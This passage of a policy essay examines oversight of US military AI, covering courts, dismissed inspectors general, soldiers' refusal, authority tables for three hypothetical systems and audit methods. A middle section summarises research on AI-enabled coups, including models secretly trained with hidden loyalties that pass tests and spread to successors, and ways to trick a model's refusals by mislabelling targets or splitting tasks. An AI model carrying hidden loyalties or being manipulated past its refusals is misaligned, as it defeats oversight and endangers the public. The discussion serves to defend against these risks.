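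The model will also flag many innocent people. Suppose 20 of the two million residents are planning sabotage, and the model flags 18 of them and one in 1,000 of everyone else. The list then contains 18 saboteurs and about 2,000 innocent people. Some of the 2,000 may end up on a watchlist or face questioning at the border, and they probably won't learn why.

The vendor's contract might not prevent any of this. OpenAI's surveillance clause rules out only intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, warns that the limit to intentional surveillance may leave out information about Americans that emerges from a broader task. Protecting a ground station is such a task. The government interprets the clause first, and a firm that disagrees can usually seek a remedy only months or years later. OpenAI also says its services won't go to the Pentagon's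 intelligence agencies without a new agreement, but the public can't tell whether this restriction covers a Space Force unit.

Michael's assurance about mass surveillance therefore depends on what counts as surveillance. According to Just Security, the Pentagon doesn't count the data it buys in bulk from brokers. These purchases have reportedly included location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023) reports that a declassified review found the intelligence agencies didn't know how much commercial data they held or what they were doing with it.

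The government can reasonably reply that foreign adversaries can buy the same data, which the ODNI policy describes as often critical to intelligence. A Pentagon lawyer quoted in The Record's *ODNI guidelines for handling commercially available data imminent* said a warrant requirement would create "serious obstacles". But a foreign buyer can't put an American on a US watchlist, so citizens have more reason to want a judge involved when their own government buys the data. The House passed a bill in 2024 to require warrants for some of these purchases, but the Senate never took it up.

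The executive also interprets the laws that limit its wars. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. In November 2025, according to the Washington Post, the Trump administration told Congress that its strikes on suspected drug boats were not "hostilities", partly because they put no American troops in danger. The Obama administration had made a similar argument about Libya in 2011. As machines take over more of the fighting from troops, this reading would exempt more wars from a vote in Congress.

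### How far courts review military decisions

Courts could settle many of these disputes, but often decline to hear them. In the late 1960s the US Army spied on civil rights groups and opponents of the Vietnam War. It used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. Some of the targets sued, but in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court ruled five to four that they couldn't challenge the programme merely because its existence discouraged them from speaking. By then a former army intelligence officer, Christopher Pyle, had exposed the spying in a magazine, and Senate hearings had helped to end it.

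People who suspect they are being surveilled today face the same obstacle, because they usually have to show that the surveillance affected them, and the proof is secret. Even a successful case is slow. The police obtained the warrant in *Chatrie* in 2019, and the case still isn't over.

Judges are even more reluctant to review strikes abroad. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that President Clinton's administration linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owner denied any link and sued. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case under the political question doctrine, which leaves some decisions to the elected branches. Courts would probably also dismiss a suit by the owner of the warehouse or the families sheltering in it.

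The same court applied that ruling in 2017 to a drone strike in Yemen that killed a cleric who preached against al-Qaeda. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the decision, asked in a separate opinion who else would check such strikes, and wrote that "congressional oversight is a joke".

American courts are more willing to act when the armed forces operate at home. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while a lawsuit continued. Courts also hear disputes over contracts and firings, as in the Anthropic litigation. But in that case Judge Rita Lin wrote that the wider questions about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lawful use were "not for this Court to answer". The Cato Institute (2026), which quotes her, thinks Congress should answer them.

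In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court reviewed the country's policy of killing suspected militants. It required well-founded information about each target, a preference for arrest where feasible, and an independent investigation afterwards, but it didn't approve or forbid the policy as a whole. Courts can therefore set standards for strikes without choosing targets. But most of the people who apply those standards are in the armed forces or work with them, and the dispute over Lavender suggests how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether they follow them.

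### Checks that those they check can remove

If courts rarely step in, much of the oversight depends on officials inside the executive branch whose job is to object. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has replaced or cut back many of them.

| Check | What changed | The government's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse | In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's | "Changing priorities"; Trump called such dismissals common |
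| Senior military lawyers | In February 2025 Hegseth moved to replace the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force | He wanted no "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief" |
| Civilian-harm staff, who help units prevent and investigate civilian deaths | In 2025 the department began winding down their office and a related centre | Hegseth wanted a focus on lethality and fewer restrictions on troops |
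| Operational test office | In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 | Some of its work was redundant and slowed fielding, and the cut would save $300 million a year |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes | In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum | The president may remove officials of the executive branch |

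A new president is entitled to new advisers, and Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general on taking office in 1981, though he later rehired several. Replacing a lawyer is less serious than abolishing the post, because the successor may be just as stubborn. The Pentagon inspector general's office kept working under an acting head, and in December 2025 it criticised Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to share details of planned strikes.

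But these changes make objecting riskier. A military lawyer who doubts a strike now knows that the secretary removed lawyers he saw as potential roadblocks. The law did little to protect the inspectors general. It requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

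The cuts to the test office matter most for AI. The office has already lost staff, and the Arms Control Association reported a proposal to cut its budget by two-thirds. The January strategy's 30-day target also leaves less time for testing. Eight firms have agreements to put their technology on classified networks. If only four of them release a new model every two months, somebody has to test one about every two weeks. Some of the office's work may have been redundant, but the need for testing has grown since the staff cuts.

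The same strategy lists testing among the "blockers" to faster adoption and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. That includes the senior review of autonomous weapons, which exists only in a directive. The board is part of Michael's office, and he is also one of the three officials who sign the review's first stage.

The executive can remove written rules as easily as staff. NSPM-11 cancelled a 2024 memorandum from President Biden, along with a framework that banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses and set minimum safeguards for them, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The new memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" but gives agencies no guidance on how to comply.

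*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) views the ban and the memorandum's testing requirements more favourably, as signs of growing caution. The administration may intend to be more cautious, but the ban covers only surveillance that the executive itself considers unlawful, and the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Biden's framework had a similar weakness. It relied almost entirely on internal oversight, and his successor cancelled it unilaterally.

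The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab, which reportedly list staffing cuts among the causes, so it is hard to tell how much harm the cuts have done.

### An army that answers to a party

China's military has no independent oversight from outside its chain of command. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party through a commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Political commissars share authority with commanders, and the body that investigates officers reports to the same commission. Voters can't remove the commission's leaders, and no independent court or legislature reviews their orders. A Chinese AI firm that publicly refused the military's terms, as Anthropic did in the United States, would have no independent court in which to sue.

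Xi has great power to punish senior officers. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior general. Together with earlier purges, this reduced the Central Military Commission from seven members to two, Xi and one other.

Xi Jinping's authority over the Chinese military doesn't ensure that he knows what his forces are doing. In 2024 Bloomberg reported American intelligence assessments that corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel. If that is true, party inspectors missed it or kept quiet, perhaps for years. An AI targeting system could similarly fail while everyone below the leader reports that it works. Independent inspectors are therefore useful even to a leader who doesn't want to be restrained.

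The Chinese Communist Party has good reason to want forces that obey. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. The party expelled and imprisoned him. The army moved in under another commander and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

### Soldiers who refuse

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Under the military's legal manual, orders are presumed lawful, so soldiers who refuse one risk conviction by a court martial if the judge finds the order lawful. But following an order is no defence if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it was unlawful. In 1971 a court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, although he claimed to have acted on orders.

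The duty to refuse illegal orders protects against obvious crimes better than against doubtful policies. A soldier can recognise that shooting prisoners is illegal, but can't easily judge a secret legal opinion about a war. Even stating the duty has become contentious. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, including Senator Mark Kelly, released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. Trump called it seditious, and the Pentagon began investigating Kelly, a retired navy captain.

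Soldiers' refusals to obey can decide whether a ruler survives. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They found that nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when soldiers and police defected. Part of the reason may be that soldiers are more likely to desert a ruler who is already losing. Defections don't always help democracy. Egypt's army abandoned President Hosni Mubarak in 2011 and seized power two years later.

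South Korea is a recent case in which soldiers' reluctance clearly helped. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag legislators out, and some didn't carry out the orders or pass them on. Within three hours, 190 legislators had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, credited the vote partly to the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

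AI could weaken this check by reducing the number of people an unlawful operation needs. Suppose each participant has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing or telling somebody. If the operation needs 500 people, the chance that at least one does so is above 99 percent. If AI lets ten people run it, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The true figures would differ because soldiers influence one another, but the army's spying in the 1960s needed 1,500 agents, and one former officer exposed it.

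### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this idea into a broader warning in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. If AI can do their work, a small group might be able to seize power without them. The paper describes three ways this could happen.

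First, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to that one person. This could start legally, for instance with a rule that military robots follow the president's orders above all others. Second, someone such as an executive or engineer at an AI firm could secretly train loyalty into a model. The model would behave normally in tests, help build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them, perhaps including systems that an army later buys. Third, a few people could use exclusive access to far better AI to plan a takeover, break into computer systems or design new weapons.

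The argument depends on three assumptions. AI has to match skilled people across a wide range of work, including some use of force. The plotters have to get the systems to do what they want, so the danger increases as developers get better at making AI obedient. And the plan has to go unnoticed by anyone who could stop it until it is too late.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a coup doesn't require a fully automated army, because a few battalions have often been enough when the rest of the army stayed out. The risk therefore doesn't depend on armies replacing their infantry, which may be a long way off. Their argument seems right for the hours in which a coup succeeds or fails. If Yoon had been able to send a few hundred obedient machines to block the Assembly's doors, the vote might not have happened. Holding power afterwards is harder, because a government still needs people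 to run hospitals, pay taxes and repair the machines.

Another objection is that opponents could use their own AI to detect a plot. That is plausible if several institutions have similar systems, but much less so if the executive controls the best models and the data. The paper therefore recommends spreading access among several bodies, buying military AI from more than one supplier, and auditing models for hidden loyalties.

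The argument counts against giving any one person control over both the systems and the people who inspect them. It doesn't favour vendors over governments, because the secret route to a coup starts most naturally inside an AI firm, and strong government inspection is one of the better defences against it. The chance of such a coup is very hard to estimate, but several of the precautions, such as using multiple suppliers, are worth taking for other reasons.

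### Machines that refuse

If AI replaces people who could refuse orders, designers could build refusal into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, argues that AI agents should refuse to break a core set of laws, especially when they exercise government power. Otherwise, it warns, governments could use "AI henchmen" that obey any instruction. Under the principles Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should likewise refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But the principles cover Anthropic's general models, and the company has said that some specialised models don't fully fit them.

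Such a refusal could be more reliable than a soldier's, since a model has no career or family to threaten. But 500 copies of one model will probably all make the same judgment, so they could all wrongly accept an order that some of 500 soldiers would doubt. Plotters could also deceive the model by describing protesters as an armed militia, or split the job into pieces that each look harmless.

Somebody also has to define "unlawful". If the vendor defines it, a private firm decides what an army may do, which is the veto Hegseth objected to. If the executive's lawyers define it, the model will refuse only what the executive already considers illegal, so the model would have approved the data purchase for the ground station. Judges have the best claim to interpret the law, but they can't rule on each order as it comes.

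A workable version would borrow the standard that applies to soldiers and cover only clear cases. Congress could list these in a statute, for example using force against legislators or judges, or deleting the records of a strike. Purchases of commercial data would stay off the list until Congress or the courts had settled the law. If the system received a listed order, it would pause until a named officer signed to override it, and would automatically notify an inspector outside the chain of command. Missile defence would again need an exemption.

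Whoever holds a model can probably train away its refusals. On a classified network, where vendors can't change a model on their own, that power will rest mainly with the executive. Under *INS v. Chadha*, Congress probably can't require a committee's consent to such changes. It could require two officials from different offices to sign off on any change to the listed refusals, and require the department to notify the defence committees before it uses the new version.

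## Dividing the authority for three systems and checking that it works

A rule that two officials must sign off on changes to a model's refusals covers only one decision. Someone must have authority over each decision in a system's life, from purchase to investigation, and officials don't always know who that is. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials from ten different Pentagon AI projects. Three of them didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small share of the department's 300 or more, and some were at an early stage, but someone building a targeting tool should know whether it will be monitored continuously once deployed.

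Authority over the three invented systems is divided by the same procedure. Each decision goes to whoever knows the most among those with the legitimacy and time to make it. That person often lacks independence, so someone outside their line of command must be told about the decision, and someone must be able to stop it before it does harm. More people can have the power to stop a system than to start it, because a wrongful halt usually does less harm than a wrongful strike.

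### A language model that ranks targets

Suppose an army corps uses a vendor's language model to read intelligence reports and propose targets. It proposes 384 targets a day, the most that four reviewers can check at five minutes per target. The model runs on a classified network, where the vendor cannot change it or see how the corps uses it.

| Decision | Who decides | Who must know | Who can stop it |
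|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Under secretary for acquisition | Defence committees and the test office | Congress, by refusing money |
| Adapt | Programme manager, a government employee | Test office | Under secretary for acquisition |
| Test | Operational test office | Defence secretary and defence committees | Defence secretary, with signed reasons |
| Approve for fielding | Under secretary for policy | Defence committees, if the testers disagreed | Test office, unless the defence secretary overrules it in writing |
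| Set limits of use | Corps commander | Operators and military lawyers | Higher commander |
| Authorise a day's work | Chief of the targeting cell | Corps commander | Corps commander |
| Approve a strike | Operator, or a senior officer if the software flags the target | Inspectors, through the log | Operator or any superior |
| Update, or move to a new region | Programme manager, or the under secretary for policy if test errors rise above a set level | Every unit, before the change | Test office everywhere, commanders in their own units |
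| Suspend | Any commander for their own unit, the test office for all units | Other units and the vendor | Under secretary for policy, who can lift a suspension with signed reasons |
| Investigate | Inspector general | Defence committees and the test office | Defence secretary, who must explain this to Congress |

The under secretary for policy approves fielding because the Senate has confirmed that official and the policy office doesn't buy or develop the software. Directive 3000.09 requires three signatures for autonomous weapons. A single signature makes it clearer who is responsible, but someone worried about political pressure could reasonably prefer three, since three people are harder to pressure than one.

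Operators approve ordinary targets because nobody else has time to review them all. They have little independence, so targets with old intelligence or civilians nearby go to a senior officer. Annett and Giordano propose something similar, with mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds. If the software flags one target in ten and each review takes 15 minutes, the senior officers need about nine and a half hours a day. Someone who distrusts operators could have senior officers review all 384 targets, which would take 96 hours a day, or twelve officers working full shifts. That is a lot of senior officers, but a corps could provide them, and it would make sense in a crowded city.

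Moving the model to a new environment counts as an update even if nobody changes the software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that a targeting model trained on forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and that tuning a model to one setting can make it worse in others. The paper proposes extra oversight for any AI that carries such risks and contributes to decisions on lethal force, including models that only advise. This boundary is better than the directive's, which excludes this model.

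An urgent repair is a harder case. The programme manager might reasonably install it first and let the testers check it within three days, provided units can go back to the old version.

The table relies heavily on the test office, which is its weakest point. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, the office oversaw between 237 and 266 programmes a year from fiscal 2021 to 2024. The number then fell sharply within a year, partly because some programmes had finished testing or ended. But GAO also found that the remaining staff were covering more weapons, often outside their expertise, and warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify any case where this had happened. If Congress doesn't restore the staff, it could give GAO the power to watch, but GAO is outside the chain of command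 and couldn't suspend anything.

### Drones that lose their radio link

Suppose a battalion launches six armed drones at a formation of tanks, and the enemy jams their radio link a few kilometres before they reach it. The drones have to finish the attack alone. War on the Rocks argues that US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

Finishing an attack can mean hitting the vehicle that a person chose or finding another one. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal, according to Tan. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find and attack its own targets. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they wouldn't select targets that an authorised operator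 hadn't already selected. The 2023 version omits this explicit rule, though a drone designed to pick new targets would still count as autonomous and need the senior review.

Tan describes a swarm sent against a tank formation that aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks, or whether the commander would be responsible if the drones then broke the law of war. The delay matters because a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel ten kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle would be only about 20 square kilometres and would probably contain far fewer other vehicles.

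Purchase and investigation can work as they do for the language model. The other decisions need different holders.

| Decision | Who decides | Who must know | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve for development and fielding | The officials who conduct the senior review | Defence committees | Any one of those officials |
| Write the rules for a lost link | Under secretary for policy, though commanders may tighten them | Test office and launch crews | Defence secretary |
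| Choose the target and launch | Battalion commander | Brigade headquarters and neighbouring units | Launch crew or brigade commander, while the link works |
| Finish the attack without a link | Nobody, since the drone follows the launch order | Brigade headquarters, which checks the site afterwards | Nobody, so the drone disarms at a set time or boundary, or if the target no longer matches |
| Update | Under secretary for policy, on the testers' results | Every launch crew | Test office, or a commander who refuses to launch |
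| Suspend | Regional commander in one region, test office everywhere | All units with the drone | Under secretary for policy, with signed reasons |

No human passes the time test once the link has failed. The battalion commander therefore has to make the last decision, with the most current information possible about the target, and the limits in the launch order replace a person's power to stop the attack. The drone should disarm if it can't find the chosen target, but not just because it has lost the link. If losing the link were enough to disarm it, the enemy could defeat every attack by jamming the link.

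A drone that only homes in on a chosen vehicle would probably be exempt from the senior review. The U.S. Department of Defense text treats guidance onto a selected target as semi-autonomous, and it includes missiles that lock on after launch if crews use them so that only the chosen targets are likely to be in view. The review is still worthwhile because a drone that flies for 20 minutes gives the surroundings much more time to change, though somebody could fairly argue that the drone is just a slower missile and that a review would keep it from troops who need it. A commander might also reasonably let the drones search for the scattered tanks in an empty desert, but the drones should give up the search on a road that refugees use.

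### A model that searches residents' data

The third system is the one a Space Force unit might build to protect its ground station by connecting a language model to commercial data on two million people. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' criteria would leave it out because it doesn't attack anyone. Testers can't determine whether a search is justified. The overseer's independence matters most here because everyone in the unit and their superiors want to find the saboteur.

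| Decision | Who decides | Who must know | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit this kind of search | Legislature, by statute | The public | Courts, if the statute violates the constitution |
| Buy or connect a data set | Defence secretary | Intelligence and defence committees | Legislature, through law or money |
| Approve or update the model | Under secretary for intelligence | Test office and the judges who handle applications | Test office, if false matches rise |
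| Run a search | Judge, on the unit's application | Inspector general, through the log | Judge, or the unit's civil liberties officer |
| Act on a result | Police or another civilian agency | The judge | Head of that agency, or a court |
| Delete the data | Judge, who sets a date in the order | Inspector general | Only the judge can extend the date |
| Investigate | Inspector general | Legislature and, once it is safe, the people searched | Defence secretary, who must explain this to Congress |

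A judge would have enough time to review each application. If the unit ran 2,000 searches a year, the judge would review eight applications each working day, which would take four hours at half an hour each. The judge is more likely to lack knowledge than time, since they hear only the unit's side. A lawyer with a security clearance could argue against the application, and an engineer could explain how often the model flags the wrong person.

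Britain gives judges a broader but less detailed role. Under its Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, an intelligence agency generally needs a minister's warrant to keep a large set of personal data, and a judicial commissioner has to approve the warrant. In an urgent case, the commissioner can decide up to three working days later. Anyone who thinks it excessive to have a judge approve each search could adopt this model and have inspectors check a sample of the searches. It seems adequate for checking whether one phone was near a fence, but not for finding out who organised a protest. If an attack looks imminent, the unit should be able to search first and apply afterwards, but it must delete the results if the judge refuses.

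A commander who wants the search is a poor judge of whether it goes too far. The executive would object that NSPM-11 already makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties, but that accountability doesn't make them impartial. EPIC calls the memorandum's assurances "lip service", though that may be unfair to its drafters.

### What more vetoes, reports and signatures cost

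Each additional office with a veto catches fewer bad decisions than the one before it. Suppose each office takes five days to review an update, with a 50 percent chance of catching a bad one and a 5 percent chance of blocking a good one.

| Offices with a veto | Bad updates caught | Good updates blocked | Delay if they work in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 5 days |
| 2 | 75% | 10% | 10 days |
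| 3 | 88% | 14% | 15 days |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 25 days |

These invented figures apply only if the offices judge independently. If all five read the same test report, they will miss many of the same faults, and the later vetoes will add even less. Some of the blocked updates would have repaired dangerous errors. Giving vetoes to two offices with different information is therefore probably better than giving them to five that read the same report.

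Moving too fast also carries risks. In a June letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect American troops and allies if a new version of Directive 3000.09 shortened testing. A temporary hold is a reasonable compromise for software. Testers can stop an update at once, but a named official can release it the same day by accepting the risk in writing.

Reporting also carries a risk, because a list of what a targeting model gets wrong would help an enemy hide from it. But reports are often missing for reasons other than secrecy. GAO found, for example, that defence officials weren't prepared to share lessons from buying AI because their policies didn't require anyone to collect them. Other reports go only to people inside the executive. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate its policies, but lets agency heads grant exceptions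 of up to a year. They must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

The public could get counts of wrong strikes and suspended systems, and committees and inspectors could get the details. If a country has only one system of a kind, even a count can reveal something about it, so a yearly total for all systems would be safer.

Sharing responsibility brings in more knowledge, but it can leave everyone thinking that someone else has checked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum puts accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But the White House text makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible "at every level of command", so several people may answer for the same search or strike. The tables therefore name one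 decider for most decisions, and other people answer only for what they contributed. If a tester reports an error rate of 2 percent when it was really 6 percent, the tester answers for the wrong figure and the under secretary answers for the decision to accept a 2 percent error rate.

The senior review of the drones is the exception, with three people signing because a mistake in a weapon that nobody can recall is harder to correct. But each should record their own reasons so that none can shift responsibility to the others.

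### Planting known errors

An allocation on paper doesn't show whether reviewers catch mistakes. One way to test this is to add errors on purpose. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with scanners that can add a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real bag.

Suppose the test office slips 50 false targets into the corps's list over 30 days. Some have coordinates that don't match the image, and others use an old photograph of a building that is now a clinic. Operators reject 30 of the 50, so the estimated catch rate is 60 percent. If they also rejected 12 of the model's own errors in those 30 days, the model probably made about 20 errors (12/0.6), and about eight got through.

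The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.
- Operators don't know which targets are false and haven't heard that a test is on.
- The test covers busy nights as well as quiet mornings.
- There are enough planted errors. With 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 74 percent, and with 200 the range would narrow to about 53 to 67 percent.

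The frequency of planted errors matters too, because a test with too many will make operators look better than they are. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Fifty planted errors among 11,520 targets is about one in 230, which is rare enough to be realistic.

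The average can also hide why operators miss errors. If they caught 24 of 25 wrong coordinates but only six of 25 outdated photographs, the total would still be 60 percent. They would need newer images, and telling them to be more vigilant would do little good.

Planting false targets in a live system is dangerous because somebody might attack one. The software should remove each false target as soon as an operator has decided on it, and the units that fire the weapons should hold a separate list of places they must not hit. If the corps can't guarantee both, the test office should use a training copy and accept that operators may guess it is a test.

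To test the search model, the inspector general could plant requests about invented people who have no connection to the ground station, and see whether the unit's lawyers pass them on. The drones need to be tested with their link jammed, on a range that has old trucks among the tanks.

### Sampling real decisions

Planted errors measure how well people check, but the number of wrong final decisions also depends on how many errors the model makes. To estimate how many final decisions are wrong, auditors can draw real decisions at random and examine each one thoroughly.

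Suppose they examine 149 approved targets and find no error. If 2 percent of all approvals were wrong, each one drawn would have a 98 percent chance of being right, and the chance of drawing 149 right ones in a row would be

0.98^149 ≈ 0.049

or just under 5 percent. With a higher error rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. The auditors can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 2 percent. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is that low. It means that an audit of this kind would wrongly clear a system with an error rate of 2 percent or more less than one time in twenty.

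Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives a quick approximation. Getting below 1 percent takes 299 clean cases, and below 0.1 percent takes nearly 3,000.

The result is reliable only if auditors draw from all approvals, including those with incomplete logs, since the worst decisions may have the worst records. They also have to recognise errors. If they miss a fifth of them, the limit rises from 2 to about 2.5 percent, and if they use the same outdated photographs as the operators, they may miss nearly all the errors those photographs cause. Each version of a system needs its own sample, because a sample that spans an update can mix a good version with a bad one.

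Auditors who find an error can't discard the sample and draw another. One error in 149 cases raises the limit to about 3.1 percent. To allow for one error and still show a rate below 2 percent, they have to plan for 236 cases from the start.

Passing the audit doesn't guarantee safety. If the corps approved 300 targets a day, an error rate just under 2 percent could still mean nearly six wrong approvals daily. The officials and commanders who set the limits have to decide whether that is acceptable, because the statistics only estimate how many errors to expect.

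For the drones, 149 test flights without a wrong target would support the same claim, but only for conditions like those on the range. At an assumed $50,000 for each drone destroyed, the flights would cost about $7.5 million. Simulation is cheaper and can help choose the hardest cases to fly, but it can't replace the flights, because it may contain the designers' mistakes.

### Reporting incidents and auditing programmes

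Some failures are too rare to show up in a sample, so people have to report them. Civil aviation learned this from a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

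The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. NASA has no power to punish pilots, so they can more easily trust it with reports of their own mistakes.

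Military AI could use the same separation. An operator who approved a wrong target would avoid punishment for an honest mistake by reporting it to the test office within ten days. Suspected war crimes would go straight to criminal investigators. This protection would need a limit for repeated carelessness. Removing names from reports may not protect an operator in a small unit, where everyone knows who was on duty.

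Nuclear power relies more on deadlines. Under long-standing US rules, a plant must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one, four or eight hours of certain types of event, and usually send a written report within 60 days. The early call lets the regulator act before anyone knows the cause. A unit that suspects its targeting model has failed could likewise warn other units the same day and explain later. The published text of NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again, although a classified annex might.

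The US Air Force generally investigates a serious accident twice. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use their testimony to discipline them. A separate board collects evidence for possible discipline and lawsuits, and its report is usually public. After a wrong strike, the test office could run the first kind of inquiry and the inspector general the second. Separate inquiries take more people, and witnesses may have to testify twice, but without them the people who know most about the strike have good reason to withhold information.

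GAO has published an AI accountability framework for auditing whole programmes, covering design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. It is written for federal agencies in general, so it can help an auditor ask who monitors a targeting model but not decide how many wrong strikes are too many. The Pentagon has few people to prepare for such audits. Its Responsible AI Division had filled only three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, and NPR reported that the department had agreed to address the shortage but hadn't done so by late October.

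### Warning signs and whom to alert

Audits and investigations take weeks, so between them somebody also has to watch for signs of trouble. Most of these signs also have an innocent explanation, so they justify asking questions before ordering a suspension.

| Warning sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | Whom to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators approve nearly every target | They have stopped checking | Somebody removes bad targets earlier | Corps commander and test office |
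| Review times fall | The list is too long for the staff | Better screens or simpler targets | Corps commander, and the inspector general if the commander set the pace |
| Waivers increase | Officials use emergencies to avoid reviews | A war has begun | Defence committees |
| Logs are missing | Somebody is hiding decisions | Jamming or damaged equipment | Inspector general |
| Reports arrive late | Nobody is responsible for them, or they contain bad news | Staff are overworked | Defence secretary and the committees awaiting them |
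| A model changes without notice | An office has bypassed the testers | An urgent security repair | Test office and every unit that uses the model |
| Nobody can say who may suspend the system | Nobody holds the power, or staff have never used it | New staff on duty | Under secretary for policy, the same day |

The approval rate means little unless compared with the model's error rate. If tests show that 5 percent of the model's proposals are wrong and operators approve 99 percent of them, operators catch at most one error in five. But if only 0.5 percent are wrong, the same approval rate may be appropriate.

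Waivers need a similar comparison. Committee staff can use the notices that section 1061 requires to count the waivers in force and see whether one weapon keeps getting new ones. A fifth waiver for the same weapon is more worrying than ten short waivers in the first month of a war.

An inspector can check the last sign by calling the operations room during a night shift, asking who may suspend the model, and then calling that person. Four reviewers who spend five minutes on each target can review 48 an hour, so if the answer takes 40 minutes, they could have approved another 32 targets.
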